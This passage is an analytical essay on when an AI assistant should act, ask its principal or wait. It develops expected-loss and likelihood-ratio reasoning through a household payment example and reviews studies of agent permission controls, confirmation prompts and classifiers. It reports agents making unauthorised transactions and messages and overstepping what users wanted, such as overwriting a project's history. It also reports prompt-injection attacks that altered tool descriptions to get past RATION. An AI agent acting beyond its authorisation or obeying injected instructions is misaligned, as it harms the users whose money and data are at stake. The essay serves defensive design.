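This is the same as requiring *p* to be above 1 − *c*/*L*. If asking costs 50 cents, an action that could lose $1 needs a probability above 50%, and one that could lose $2,000 needs a probability above 99.975%.

The idea of weighing whether to act or ask first is older than language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz compared the expected value of acting, doing nothing and asking in LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats an agent's questions as a case of the value-of-information problem from the 1950s and 1960s, in which someone decides whether reducing uncertainty before acting is worth the time or money it takes.

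The rule assumes that an impostor can't answer the question. If a share *e* of impostors can, the expected loss from asking is *c* + (1 − *p*) × *e* × *L*. When the assistant asks "Are you sure?" in the kitchen, the lodger can say yes as easily as Ruth, so *e* is close to 1 and the question takes time but prevents almost no loss.

The probability *p* must cover authority as well as identity, so it is close to zero if Ruth alone asks for a payment that also needs her brother's consent. The rule doesn't cover instructions that the assistant reads in an invoice. The assistant has to check the source of those instructions separately.

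Attention is hard to measure. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) takes the value of an agent's work and subtracts a measure of the attention it demands from the user. The exchange rate between the two is the amount of value a user would give up to save one unit of attention. The paper also gives agents an interruption budget, which is a maximum number of questions. The agent should save these questions for the requests with the highest expected loss, even if that means not asking about an earlier request that narrowly passed the test for asking.

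The loss from an early mistake can grow as an agent works, because later steps build on it. Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, chose when an agent should stop for confirmation by minimising the expected time users spend finding and correcting errors and redoing work. Their method reduced task time by 13.54% compared with a single confirmation at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The study covered the agent's own errors, but an unauthorised first step can spoil later steps in the same way.

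### Waiting as a third option

The assistant can also wait. If *d* is the expected cost of the delay, it compares three numbers and chooses the smallest:

- acting now costs (1 − *p*) × *L*
- asking costs *c*
- waiting costs *d*

Waiting helps only if better evidence will arrive by itself, for instance when Ruth comes home at six and approves the day's payments on her phone. The harm from delay, *d*, also changes with time. If the rent is due at midnight, *d* is close to zero at four in the afternoon and may be large at half past eleven.

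Asking involves waiting too, because people don't answer at once. In the model of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a question has a fee for submitting it, a fee for the answer, and a cost *w* for each period of waiting. If the answer takes 1/*a* periods on average, the full cost of asking is:

*c* = submission fee + answer fee + *w*/*a*

The agent in this model can also search for the answer itself. For a single task, the best policy is to ask after a certain number of failed searches. In one set of calculations, the agent asked at once when the submission fee was 1.5 or less, after three failed searches when it was 8, and after six when it was 60. Ruth's assistant might search by looking up whose code last opened the front door, which is no burden to her.

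### How a signal changes the odds

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 90% is the same as odds of 9 to 1. Odds are convenient here because each new signal changes them by multiplication:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often the signal appears in the two cases:

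likelihood ratio = chance of the signal if the requester is the principal ÷ chance of the signal if the requester is someone else

A ratio of 1 means the signal is equally common in both cases, so it is no evidence. The ratio can be high only if the signal is rare when Ruth is absent, so a signal that nearly always appears when she is there can still be almost worthless if it also appears often when she isn't.

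A missing signal also changes the odds, by a different ratio. Suppose Ruth's phone is on the home network for 95% of her requests and, because she often leaves it at home, for 76% of other people's. Finding the phone multiplies the odds that the request is hers by 0.95/0.76, or 1.25. Not finding it divides them by 0.24/0.05, or 4.8. The phone's absence is therefore much stronger evidence than its presence, provided that the assistant can rule out a flat battery.

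The prior odds, which are the odds before any signal, come from experience with similar requests. If Ruth made nine in ten of the earlier requests at this speaker, the prior odds are 9 to 1. But most of those requests were probably for music and timers. A thief has more reason to ask for a transfer than for a song, so the prior odds for transfers may be lower.

### A worked example with invented figures

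All the figures in this example are invented, and the amounts are in dollars. The prior odds are 9 to 1, and asking Ruth costs $0.50. The voice check accepts Ruth in 96% of cases and other people in 4%, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 0.96/0.04 = 24. The phone on the home network has the ratio of 1.25 calculated above. The assistant has both signals:

9 × 24 × 1.25 = 270

The odds are 270 to 1 that the requester is Ruth, so the chance that it is someone else is 1/271, or about 0.37%.

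| Evidence so far | Odds that it is Ruth | Expected loss on a $1 light setting | Expected loss on a $2,000 transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | $0.10 | $200 |
| Voice match | 216 to 1 | $0.0046 | $9.22 |
| Voice match and phone | 270 to 1 | $0.0037 | $7.38 |

For the light, the expected loss is far below $0.50, so the assistant should act. It didn't need the signals, since the prior alone gave an expected loss of $0.10. For the transfer, the expected loss is almost fifteen times the cost of asking, so the assistant should ask, even though it is 99.6% sure it is dealing with Ruth.

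Now suppose the lodger may have a recording of Ruth, and that the voice check accepts recordings 80% of the time. The ratio for a voice match falls from 24 to 0.96/0.80 = 1.2, and the odds become:

9 × 1.2 × 1.25 = 13.5

The expected loss on the transfer rises to $2,000/14.5, or about $138, only because of a change in who else could have produced the sound. The sound itself and the result of the voice check are the same.

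Now suppose the assistant starts again from the prior and has only a passkey check, which Ruth passes 99% of the time and anyone else passes 0.01% of the time. The ratio is 0.99/0.0001 = 9,900, the odds are 89,100 to 1, and the expected loss on the transfer is about $0.02. The passkey check alone is much better evidence than the voice and the phone together.

The passkey check is also a way of asking Ruth, because she has to touch a sensor or enter a PIN. If she hasn't already done so for this transfer, the check costs about $0.50 and leaves an expected loss of $0.02, which is still much better than acting on the voice and the phone. Ways of asking differ in cost and strength, and *A Requirement-Based Framework for Engineering Adaptive Authentication* (2026) proposes choosing the authentication method with the best balance of security, usability and performance in the circumstances.

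The result depends heavily on the 0.01% false-accept rate. If the lodger might have seen Ruth enter her PIN, and the chance of someone else passing is therefore 1%, the expected loss is $2.24 and a single passkey check is no longer enough. With these figures, the false-accept rate has to stay below about 1 in 450 for a single check to be enough.

### Setting the ratio for the strongest attacker

Websites have used scores of this kind for years to detect stolen passwords. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, classified sign-ins as normal or suspicious from details such as the network address. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, tested their method on 31.3 million sign-in attempts by 3.3 million users of a Norwegian telecommunications company. The score multiplies one fraction for each feature of the sign-in by a final fraction for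 the user:

risk score = [chance of the feature among all users ÷ chance of the feature in this user's genuine sign-ins] × … × [chance that an attack targets this user ÷ this user's share of genuine sign-ins]

Each feature's fraction is an inverted likelihood ratio, so a high score means high risk. If the score exceeds a threshold, the service asks for further proof, such as a code sent by email.

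The numerator of each feature's fraction is the weak point. It should describe attackers, but a service rarely knows which values attackers will show, so the formula uses all users instead. This works if an attacker resembles a random customer, but one who knows Ruth's city and browser will choose values that are common in her history and get a safe score.

Wiefling and colleagues therefore tested four attackers who all had the password. The naive attacker came from a random address anywhere in the world. The VPN attacker used an address in the victim's country, and the targeted attacker also imitated the victim's likely location, device and browser. For the very targeted attacker, the researchers replayed 87 real account takeovers that the company had discovered. The table gives the median number of sign-ins between requests for further proof, for users with twelve earlier sign-ins.

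| Attacker | Share of attacks caught | A genuine user must give further proof |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99% | Every 6th sign-in |
| VPN | 99% | Every 4th sign-in |
| Targeted | 99% | Every 4th sign-in |
| Very targeted | 94% | Every sign-in |
| Very targeted | 78% | Every 6th sign-in |

When the system made one request per six sign-ins, it caught 99% of naive attackers and 78% of real takeovers. *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021), an earlier study of a smaller service, also found that the number of requests depends strongly on the assumed attacker. A detection rate is therefore meaningful only if the type of attacker is stated.

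An average over all attackers would hide a system's failure to stop some kinds of attack. About 97% of the attacks that Wiefling and colleagues identified came from outside the victim's country, so a system that stopped only those would stop about 97% of attacks while missing every one from inside the country. The 4% false-accept rate for the voice check in Ruth's kitchen is a similar average, taken over people who aren't trying to sound like her.

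The assistant's designer should first decide which attackers the system has to withstand, then set each ratio for the strongest of them. If they include the lodger with a recording, the ratio for a voice match is 1.2 instead of 24. Weighting each attacker by how common they are might seem fairer, but it requires knowing what share of impostors have a recording. If the share is one in ten, other people pass the voice check in 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 80% = 11.6% of cases, and the expected loss on the transfer is about $21. Nobody knows the real share, though, and it can change in a day if the lodger discovers that recordings work.

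### Why correlated signals must not be multiplied

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent both when the requester is Ruth and when it is somebody else. Suppose the kitchen has a second microphone, and its voice check also reports a match. If the assistant multiplies by 24 again, the odds rise from 270:1 to 6,480:1, and the expected loss on the $2,000 transfer falls to $0.31. That is below the cost of asking, so the assistant would send the money without asking.

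The second microphone has heard the same sound as the first. If the voice belongs to Ruth's sister and fooled one check, it will almost certainly fool the other. The right ratio for the second signal takes the first one into account:

second ratio = chance of the second match if it is Ruth and the first check matched ÷ chance of the second match if it is someone else and the first check matched

Both chances are close to 100%, so their ratio is close to 1. The odds stay at about 270 to 1, or 13.5 to 1 if the sound could be a recording.

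Signals that measure different things can still fail together. When Shrestha and colleagues warmed the air around a temperature sensor, the air also became drier, which changed the humidity reading. Their system used four physical sensors with a single classifier. A false temperature reading raised the rate of false accepts from 7.5% to 8.3%, and a false humidity reading raised it to 15.3%, but the two together raised it to 29.6%. Testing the sensors one at a time would have underestimated the effect of a disturbance that changes both readings.

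A network address also reveals the network operator and the country, so treating a match on each as separate evidence would mostly count the same fact three times. Wiefling and colleagues therefore combine all three into a single feature, giving the full address a weight of 0.6, the operator 0.3 and the country 0.1. To calculate the score, they then multiply that feature by the one for the browser and device, which overlaps with it much less.

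Ruth's assistant could group its signals by what one person could obtain at once. Her phone's network connection, its Bluetooth signal and a message from her chat app belong in one group, because anyone holding the unlocked phone has all three. Her voice and a spoken code belong in another, since one recording may contain both. The assistant should use only the strongest ratio from each group, unless tests have shown how often the group's signals fail together. The groups may still not be independent. The lodger can hold Ruth's phone while playing a recording of her voice, so if the assistant is meant to guard against him, the designer has to set one ratio for both signals together.

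### How presence evidence ages

The worked example treats every signal as fresh. If Ruth passed a check ten minutes ago, the assistant also has to consider whether she has left since. Suppose her stays in the kitchen last 30 minutes on average and end at random, which means that she is equally likely to leave in any minute, however long she has been there. The chance that she is still there *t* minutes after the check is:

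chance of presence = *e*^(−*t*/30)

Here *e* is the mathematical constant of about 2.718, and the formula assumes that the check itself was certain.

| Time since the check | Chance that Ruth is still there |
|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | 95% |
| 5 minutes | 85% |
| 10 minutes | 72% |
| 30 minutes | 37% |

The chance that Ruth is still there falls below 95% after about a minute and a half. After ten minutes, an assistant that paid $2,000 on the assumption that she was still there would have an expected loss of about 28% of the money, or $567.

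How long the evidence stays good enough depends on the action. The $1 light setting requires a probability above 50%, and the probability stays that high for about 21 minutes. The $2,000 transfer requires 99.975%, and the probability stays that high for less than half a second. In practice, no earlier sign of presence, however strong, can support such a transfer, so Ruth has to approve the transfer itself. Her signature over the payee and the amount remains evidence of her permission after she leaves the room.

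Departures are partly predictable. Ruth is unlikely to leave while a pan is on the stove and very likely to leave at half past eight on a workday. If a working sensor covers the only door and nobody has passed it, the chance that she is still there hardly falls over time. If the sensor detects someone leaving, the assistant should lower its estimate at once instead of following the formula's gradual decline.

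### The case for fixed rules

Many designers prefer fixed rules, such as "a voice match alone never authorises a transfer". Ruth can read such a rule and object to it. If money goes missing, an investigator can check whether the assistant followed it. A score of 99.6% is much harder to check, because a bad prior, a ratio set for the wrong attacker or two overlapping signals may have distorted it without making it look any less precise.

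The rate of attacks is also mostly unknown. The telecommunications company that Wiefling and colleagues worked with knew of 87 takeovers among 12.5 million successful sign-ins, about one in 144,000. That count excludes any takeovers the company missed, and a household has far less data than the company did. Without attack data, the researchers assumed that every user was equally likely to be a target. They also tried adding data on failed sign-ins, and concluded that services should use attack data "with caution or not at all".

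Letting a language model supply the numbers doesn't solve this. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes that a model judge each new task an agent requests to perform. The model lists the permissions and calculates a risk score from fixed ratings for each tool. It also estimates its own uncertainty, for example from how much its answers vary across repeated judgments. The request goes to a human if either number exceeds its threshold. In one of the paper's two examples, a firewall change scores 9.5 out of 10 for risk and 0.75 for uncertainty, exceeding the thresholds of 8.0 and 0.6. In the other, a routine sales summary scores 3.0 and 0.10 and goes through.

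Fleming and colleagues report no measurements, and they leave open how to make the model's stated uncertainty match its actual error rate. Until the two match, 0.10 can't be used as 1 − *p*. The two thresholds also apply separately, so a task that falls just short of both goes through, even though a fairly large loss combined with a fairly high chance of error may be the worst case.

An average can also hide a small chance of a large loss. The expected loss of $7.38 on Ruth's transfer comes from a 0.37% chance of losing $2,000. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) therefore includes a measure of tail risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, alongside fraud losses and the cost of lost business. If the agent relies on voice and phone for the transfer, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases is $738. A household that couldn't survive losing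 its savings should set a hard limit, even if the expected loss is small.

### What scores add to rules

Fixed rules depend on the same estimates as a calculated limit but leave them unstated. A rule that allows voice payments up to $100 is based on some estimate of how likely an impostor is and how inconvenient it is to ask for confirmation. Calculating the limit at least makes those estimates explicit, so the household can correct them.

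Rules that check one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false log entry that makes an agent restart a service again and again. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, identifies limiting such combined effects as one of the two main gaps in current systems.

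RATION tracks accumulated risk during a task. The idea of comparing risk with an acceptable level goes back to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, but few systems adopted it. Du and colleagues argue that agents make it more useful, because they act at machine speed and the threat of punishment doesn't deter them. RATION works in three steps:

1. A language model extracts explicit limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum per transfer or a maximum number of emails.
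2. It matches the request to a category of earlier tasks, which supplies a list of permitted tools and three thresholds: for all tool calls, for calls that change something or contact a third party, and for the amount of text processed. By default, each threshold is the level that 95% of earlier harmless tasks stayed below.
3. Ordinary code checks every call. It blocks a call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool not on the list. If a call exceeds a threshold, the code holds it and tells the agent to reconsider.

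Du and colleagues added these controls one at a time and measured how often instructions hidden in outside content achieved the attacker's goal. They tested on AgentDyn, which is a set of open-ended tasks, and on the telecommunications tasks from a larger benchmark called DTap.

| Controls in force | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Successful attacks, DTap telecommunications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
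| Explicit limits on single actions | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Also explicit limits on totals | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Also the list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Also thresholds from earlier tasks | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Fixed limits and the tool list achieved most of the reduction in successful attacks. The statistical thresholds helped on AgentDyn, but the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%, and the thresholds stopped no further attacks on DTap. Limits on totals, which are also fixed rules, more than halved successful attacks on AgentDyn. These results support rules that count across a whole task more than they support scores.

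The results also depend on the attacker. Optimising attacks against RATION raised their success rate on the DTap tasks from 6.4% to 12.0% with one method and to 15.7% with another. Most of the successful attacks had altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which Du and colleagues had assumed to be trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each task, another fixed check, reduced both rates to 1.2%.

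### Combining the two

A system can use estimates without letting them make the final decision. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, have a language model answer five set questions about each tool call:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the goal clear?
- Could the action cause irreversible harm or reveal private data?
- Does the tool serve the goal?
- Does the request justify the details of the call, such as the payee?

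The model has to choose each answer from a short list. An ordered set of fixed rules then allows or denies the call, and denies any call that no rule covers. The lists give 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 combinations of answers, so a person can check the decision for each. Content that the agent retrieves can't influence the first two answers, because the model bases them only on the user's request.

In tests with two open-weight models, Ma and colleagues found MetaPermit's decisions 31% more consistent than those of a model that authorised calls directly, and no malicious call went through. The model can still answer a question wrongly, and the fixed rules, even if applied correctly, will then rely on a false description. MetaPermit also assumes that the request really came from the user, so a presence check would have to come first.

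*AIRGuard* (2026) uses a risk estimate that can make the system ask the user, isolate an action or block it, but can never permit an action that the task or policy doesn't cover. If the estimate is uncertain, the system becomes stricter. A wrong estimate can therefore make the system ask an unnecessary question or skip a necessary one, but it can't give the agent new permissions.

For Ruth's assistant, the designer can do the calculation in advance and turn the result into rules. Since 1 − *p* equals 1/(1 + odds), acting is cheaper than asking as long as

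*L* < *c* × (1 + odds)

With the invented figures and a question that costs $0.50, this gives the following limits.

| Evidence | Strongest attacker in scope | Odds | Largest loss without asking again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice match and phone | Nobody who imitates Ruth | 270 to 1 | $135.50 |
| Voice match and phone | Someone with a recording | 13.5 to 1 | $7.25 |
| Passkey check for this action | Someone without her PIN or finger | 89,100 to 1 | $44,550 |

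The household might round the second limit to $7 and set the third far lower, because a loss of $44,550 could ruin the household. The assistant then applies the limits without calculating a score. The designer revises them when a test or an incident shows that a ratio was wrong.

The limits have to apply to totals. If the lodger plays a recording and asks for $7 twenty times, each payment is within the limit, but all twenty depend on the same doubtful voice. The total at stake is $140 and the expected loss is $9.66, almost twenty times the cost of a question. The assistant should add up everything it has paid since Ruth last passed a strong check, and contact her before the total exceeds $7.

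## Requiring the principal to watch or confirm

If Ruth is at home when the assistant reaches a step that needs her, its designer can involve her in two ways. The assistant can prepare the payment alone, then stop and ask her to confirm it. Or it can work only while she watches, and pause when she turns to something else. With confirmation, Ruth makes one decision at a moment the assistant picks. Watching lets her catch a mistake at any point, but she has to notice it and press stop before the payment goes through.

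### Operator's confirmations

Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025 and has since retired, used both designs. It carried out tasks such as ordering groceries by reading screenshots of a web browser, clicking and typing. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a test in which a version without safeguards attempted 100 tasks like those the company expected from users. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, 8 of which a user could easily reverse within a few minutes. The other 5 were harder to undo or possibly severe: the agent emailed the wrong recipient, twice removed email labels in bulk by mistake, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and ordered the wrong food item.

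OpenAI then trained Operator to stop before finalising any action that affects the outside world. For example, it would draft an email, describe the draft and ask whether to send it. In a test of 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI also trained it to refuse some high-risk tasks, including banking transactions, so it would probably not have paid Daniel even with Ruth's approval.

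According to OpenAI, confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. The system card gives no calculation for this figure, and a question prevents a mistake only if the user notices what is wrong:

share of mistakes stopped = share of mistakes the agent asks about × share of those the user rejects

If the agent asks for confirmation on 92% of its mistakes, and every mistake counts equally, the user has to reject about 98% of the mistakes it asks about to reach a 90% reduction. The 607-task test measured only whether Operator asked.

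Later models are about as reliable at asking for confirmation. OpenAI (2025) reported in May of that year that a new version of Operator asked in 94% of cases, and in all of the financial transactions in the test. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for confirmations in general. Four earlier models scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on the general measure.

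OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead measures the results of the agent's actions. OpenAI placed models in realistic workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It tested the models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
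|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| All unintended outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions and over a third of Astra's. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke errors, so unauthorised transactions should be less common in ordinary use. A model may still fail to follow a written policy, so the payment tool should also refuse any call without an approval.

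### Watch mode, from Operator to Atlas

On some websites, such as email services, Operator also required the user to supervise it. In this "watch mode", it paused when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task after returning.

OpenAI kept the idea for ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) said that the agent would pause on sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. On other sites, supervision was optional. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "You can watch it or you don't have to." The demonstration included buttons for taking control and for stopping the agent.

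A day after the launch, OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, explained that watch mode required the user to keep the sensitive tab active and would pause the agent if they moved away. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, the software developer Willison (2025) tried to trigger watch mode on GitHub and on an online banking site. Both times, the agent carried on even after he switched to another application. He compared watch mode to a driver-assistance system that requires hands on the wheel, and wanted to see it work before counting it as a meaningful protection.

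One person's attempt on two sites can't show how often watch mode failed. OpenAI may not have classified those sites as sensitive, or the detection may not have worked. Either way, a user who relied on the pause could not know in advance whether it would happen.

TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026) reported that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for the product that replaced Operator, still describes a watch mode but says the agent is no longer available either.

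### What current agents require

OpenAI's current products rely mainly on confirmation. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent that uses a browser on a remote computer and can continue after the user closes their own. It pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. It should ask in the chat before any action that is hard to reverse or creates a financial, legal or other real-world commitment, such as a payment. By default, it also asks before visiting a new website, but consequential actions need separate approval, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* notes.

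Atlas's replacement is a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says the user can follow the agent's work on the page, but doesn't list watching as a requirement. The app asks for confirmation before sensitive steps, which include purchases and sharing personal information, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

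Anthropic leaves it to users to watch its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, and advises them to stop a task immediately if the agent opens unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. Since August 2026, a second model has reviewed most of these actions by default on individual and team plans.

### What an active tab proves

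Watch mode detects activity on the computer and which page is in front. These signals establish less than the word "watch" suggests.

| What the designer wants to know | What an active tab contributes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is Ruth there? | Someone recently used the computer and left this page open | The lodger used it, or the agent produced the clicks itself |
| Is she paying attention? | She could see the page if she looked | She is draining pasta with her back to the screen |
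| Does she understand the step? | Nothing | She sees "Daniel" and doesn't notice that it's the wrong Daniel |

A camera that tracked Ruth's eyes would help the assistant tell whether she was paying attention, but it would intrude considerably on her privacy, and people can look at a line of text without taking it in. To find out whether she has understood a payment, the assistant needs a response from her that depends on the payment's details.

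Watch mode can also fail when Ruth is being careful. If she opens another tab to look up Daniel's account number, the agent pauses because she has left the page. If this happens often enough, she learns to keep the agent's tab in front and check less.

Even full attention may not be enough, since an agent can fill in and submit a form faster than a person can read it. More realistically, watch mode makes it likely that somebody is near the stop button. This helps with slow or repetitive work, such as sorting an inbox, where Ruth can see the first wrong deletion and stop the agent before it makes a hundred more. A single payment needs confirmation beforehand because it may go through before she can stop it.

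### How often people approve

Most of the published figures on how people answer an agent's questions come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

A high approval rate can't by itself establish that human approval no longer works as a safety control, though Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* takes the 93% as a sign that it doesn't. If only one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all prompts. Testing whether people read the prompts requires showing them one they ought to reject.

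Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

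The testers had less reason to be careful than Ruth does, because the code and the computer weren't theirs. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was about to replace these prompts with its own product. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

If Operator's users had been as inattentive as the average tester, confirmations would have stopped about 12.5% of mistakes (0.92 × 0.136, by the formula above) instead of 90%. The true figure was probably higher, because Operator asked for confirmation less often than a coding agent and its questions were easier to understand. But the figure depends almost entirely on the user, and OpenAI's test didn't include users.

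People also avoid prompts when they can. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied interactive use of Claude Code by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5% for new users.

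Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a change from checking each action to stepping in when something seems unusual. That may be a sensible use of attention, but the figures could have other explanations. Experienced users may set harder tasks, and a longer turn offers more opportunities to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The number of interruptions also doesn't show how often users stepped in too late to prevent a mistake.

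Programmers can often step in late, because they can restore an earlier version of a file. Ruth may not get her 400 pounds back, so experience with the assistant is a poor reason to let her supervise payments occasionally instead of approving them, though it's a better reason to stop asking her about the lights.

### Fewer prompts in better places

Before it starts work, Claude Code also asks users to approve a plan describing what it intends to do. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison is imperfect, because many people probably reject a plan because they want to improve it, not because they think it is dangerous. But it suggests that the same users read more carefully when a question comes at a natural break and concerns something they care about.

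This means the assistant should ask Ruth once about the whole task and again only before the step that commits her to something. If she asks it to pay the month's bills, it can open them, add them up and prepare the transfers without asking, since she can discard all of that. It then shows her the list of payments for approval. If it asked before opening each bill, she would have said yes a dozen times before she saw the first payee.

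The assistant should ask for final confirmation once the details are settled. If Ruth approves "the cheapest flight" and the assistant then chooses one, she hasn't seen the date or the airport. Asking for permission at the start is convenient, but it can't replace the final confirmation because the details haven't been chosen yet.

Showing fewer prompts won't be enough alone, because about five out of six of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Further improvement has to come both from changing what the prompt shows and from checks that fatigue doesn't affect.

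### Automated approval

Auto mode in Claude Code replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic describes these steps:

1. Actions that can only read, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without review.
2. A fast check answers yes or no to everything else. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the fast check blocks an action, a slower one reasons about it and makes the final decision.
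4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring the person back in.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

Anthropic gave it the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals give the overlap between the two:

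| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgment to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands. Automated review is therefore a large improvement for people who approve almost everything. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, and announced on 22 October that most other Claude apps would follow.

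The objection is that automation moves the error elsewhere, from a tired person who approves without reading to a classifier that treats a vague request as consent. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier allowed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Ruth might similarly ask her agent to "sort out the rent" without saying whom to pay or how much.

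OpenAI's comparable system, Auto-review, has a similar weakness. In OpenAI's tests for always-on agents, it rejected somewhat fewer forbidden actions when it was unclear what the user had authorised. On a separate computer-use benchmark in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Auto-review reduced the rate of unsafe outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra, so it helps less with a more careful model.

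Evidence from ordinary use tentatively favours automation over manual approval. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

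Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and recommends human review where the stakes are high. Ruth's payment also needs human review because a classifier can recognise that deleting a database is dangerous, but can't tell a transfer to the right Daniel from a transfer to the wrong one. The assistant can leave reversible steps to an automated reviewer, but it still needs Ruth to confirm the payee.

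### What a confirmation screen must show

Each of the five serious mistakes in OpenAI's test involved a detail that a user could have corrected, so they suggest which details Ruth needs to see.

| Mistake | What the screen should show | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| An email to the wrong recipient | The full name and the exact address or account, and whether it is new | Daniel Reyes, account ending 4471, first payment |
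| Labels removed in bulk, twice | How many items the action affects, and which ones | One payment, not a monthly order |
| A reminder with the wrong date | The full date and time | Today, as soon as she approves |
| The wrong item in a food order | The exact item, quantity and total cost | £400.00 from her current account |

One of Operator's sample questions falls short of this because it leaves out how many emails would be deleted. Operator told the user that it had selected all the emails under a label and was about to delete them, then asked whether to proceed. A user who expected 30 emails would approve the deletion of 3,000.

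The screen should also mark any detail the assistant supplied. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared computer system. The agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's, and tried to delete it. If Ruth said only "Daniel" and has two Daniels in her contacts, the screen should show that the assistant chose between them.

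Ruth also needs to know where the request came from. A message such as "A voice in the kitchen asked for this at 16:00" or "This comes from an invoice in your inbox" lets her recognise a request she never made. The assistant shouldn't state on the screen that Ruth asked for the payment if its only evidence is a matching voice.

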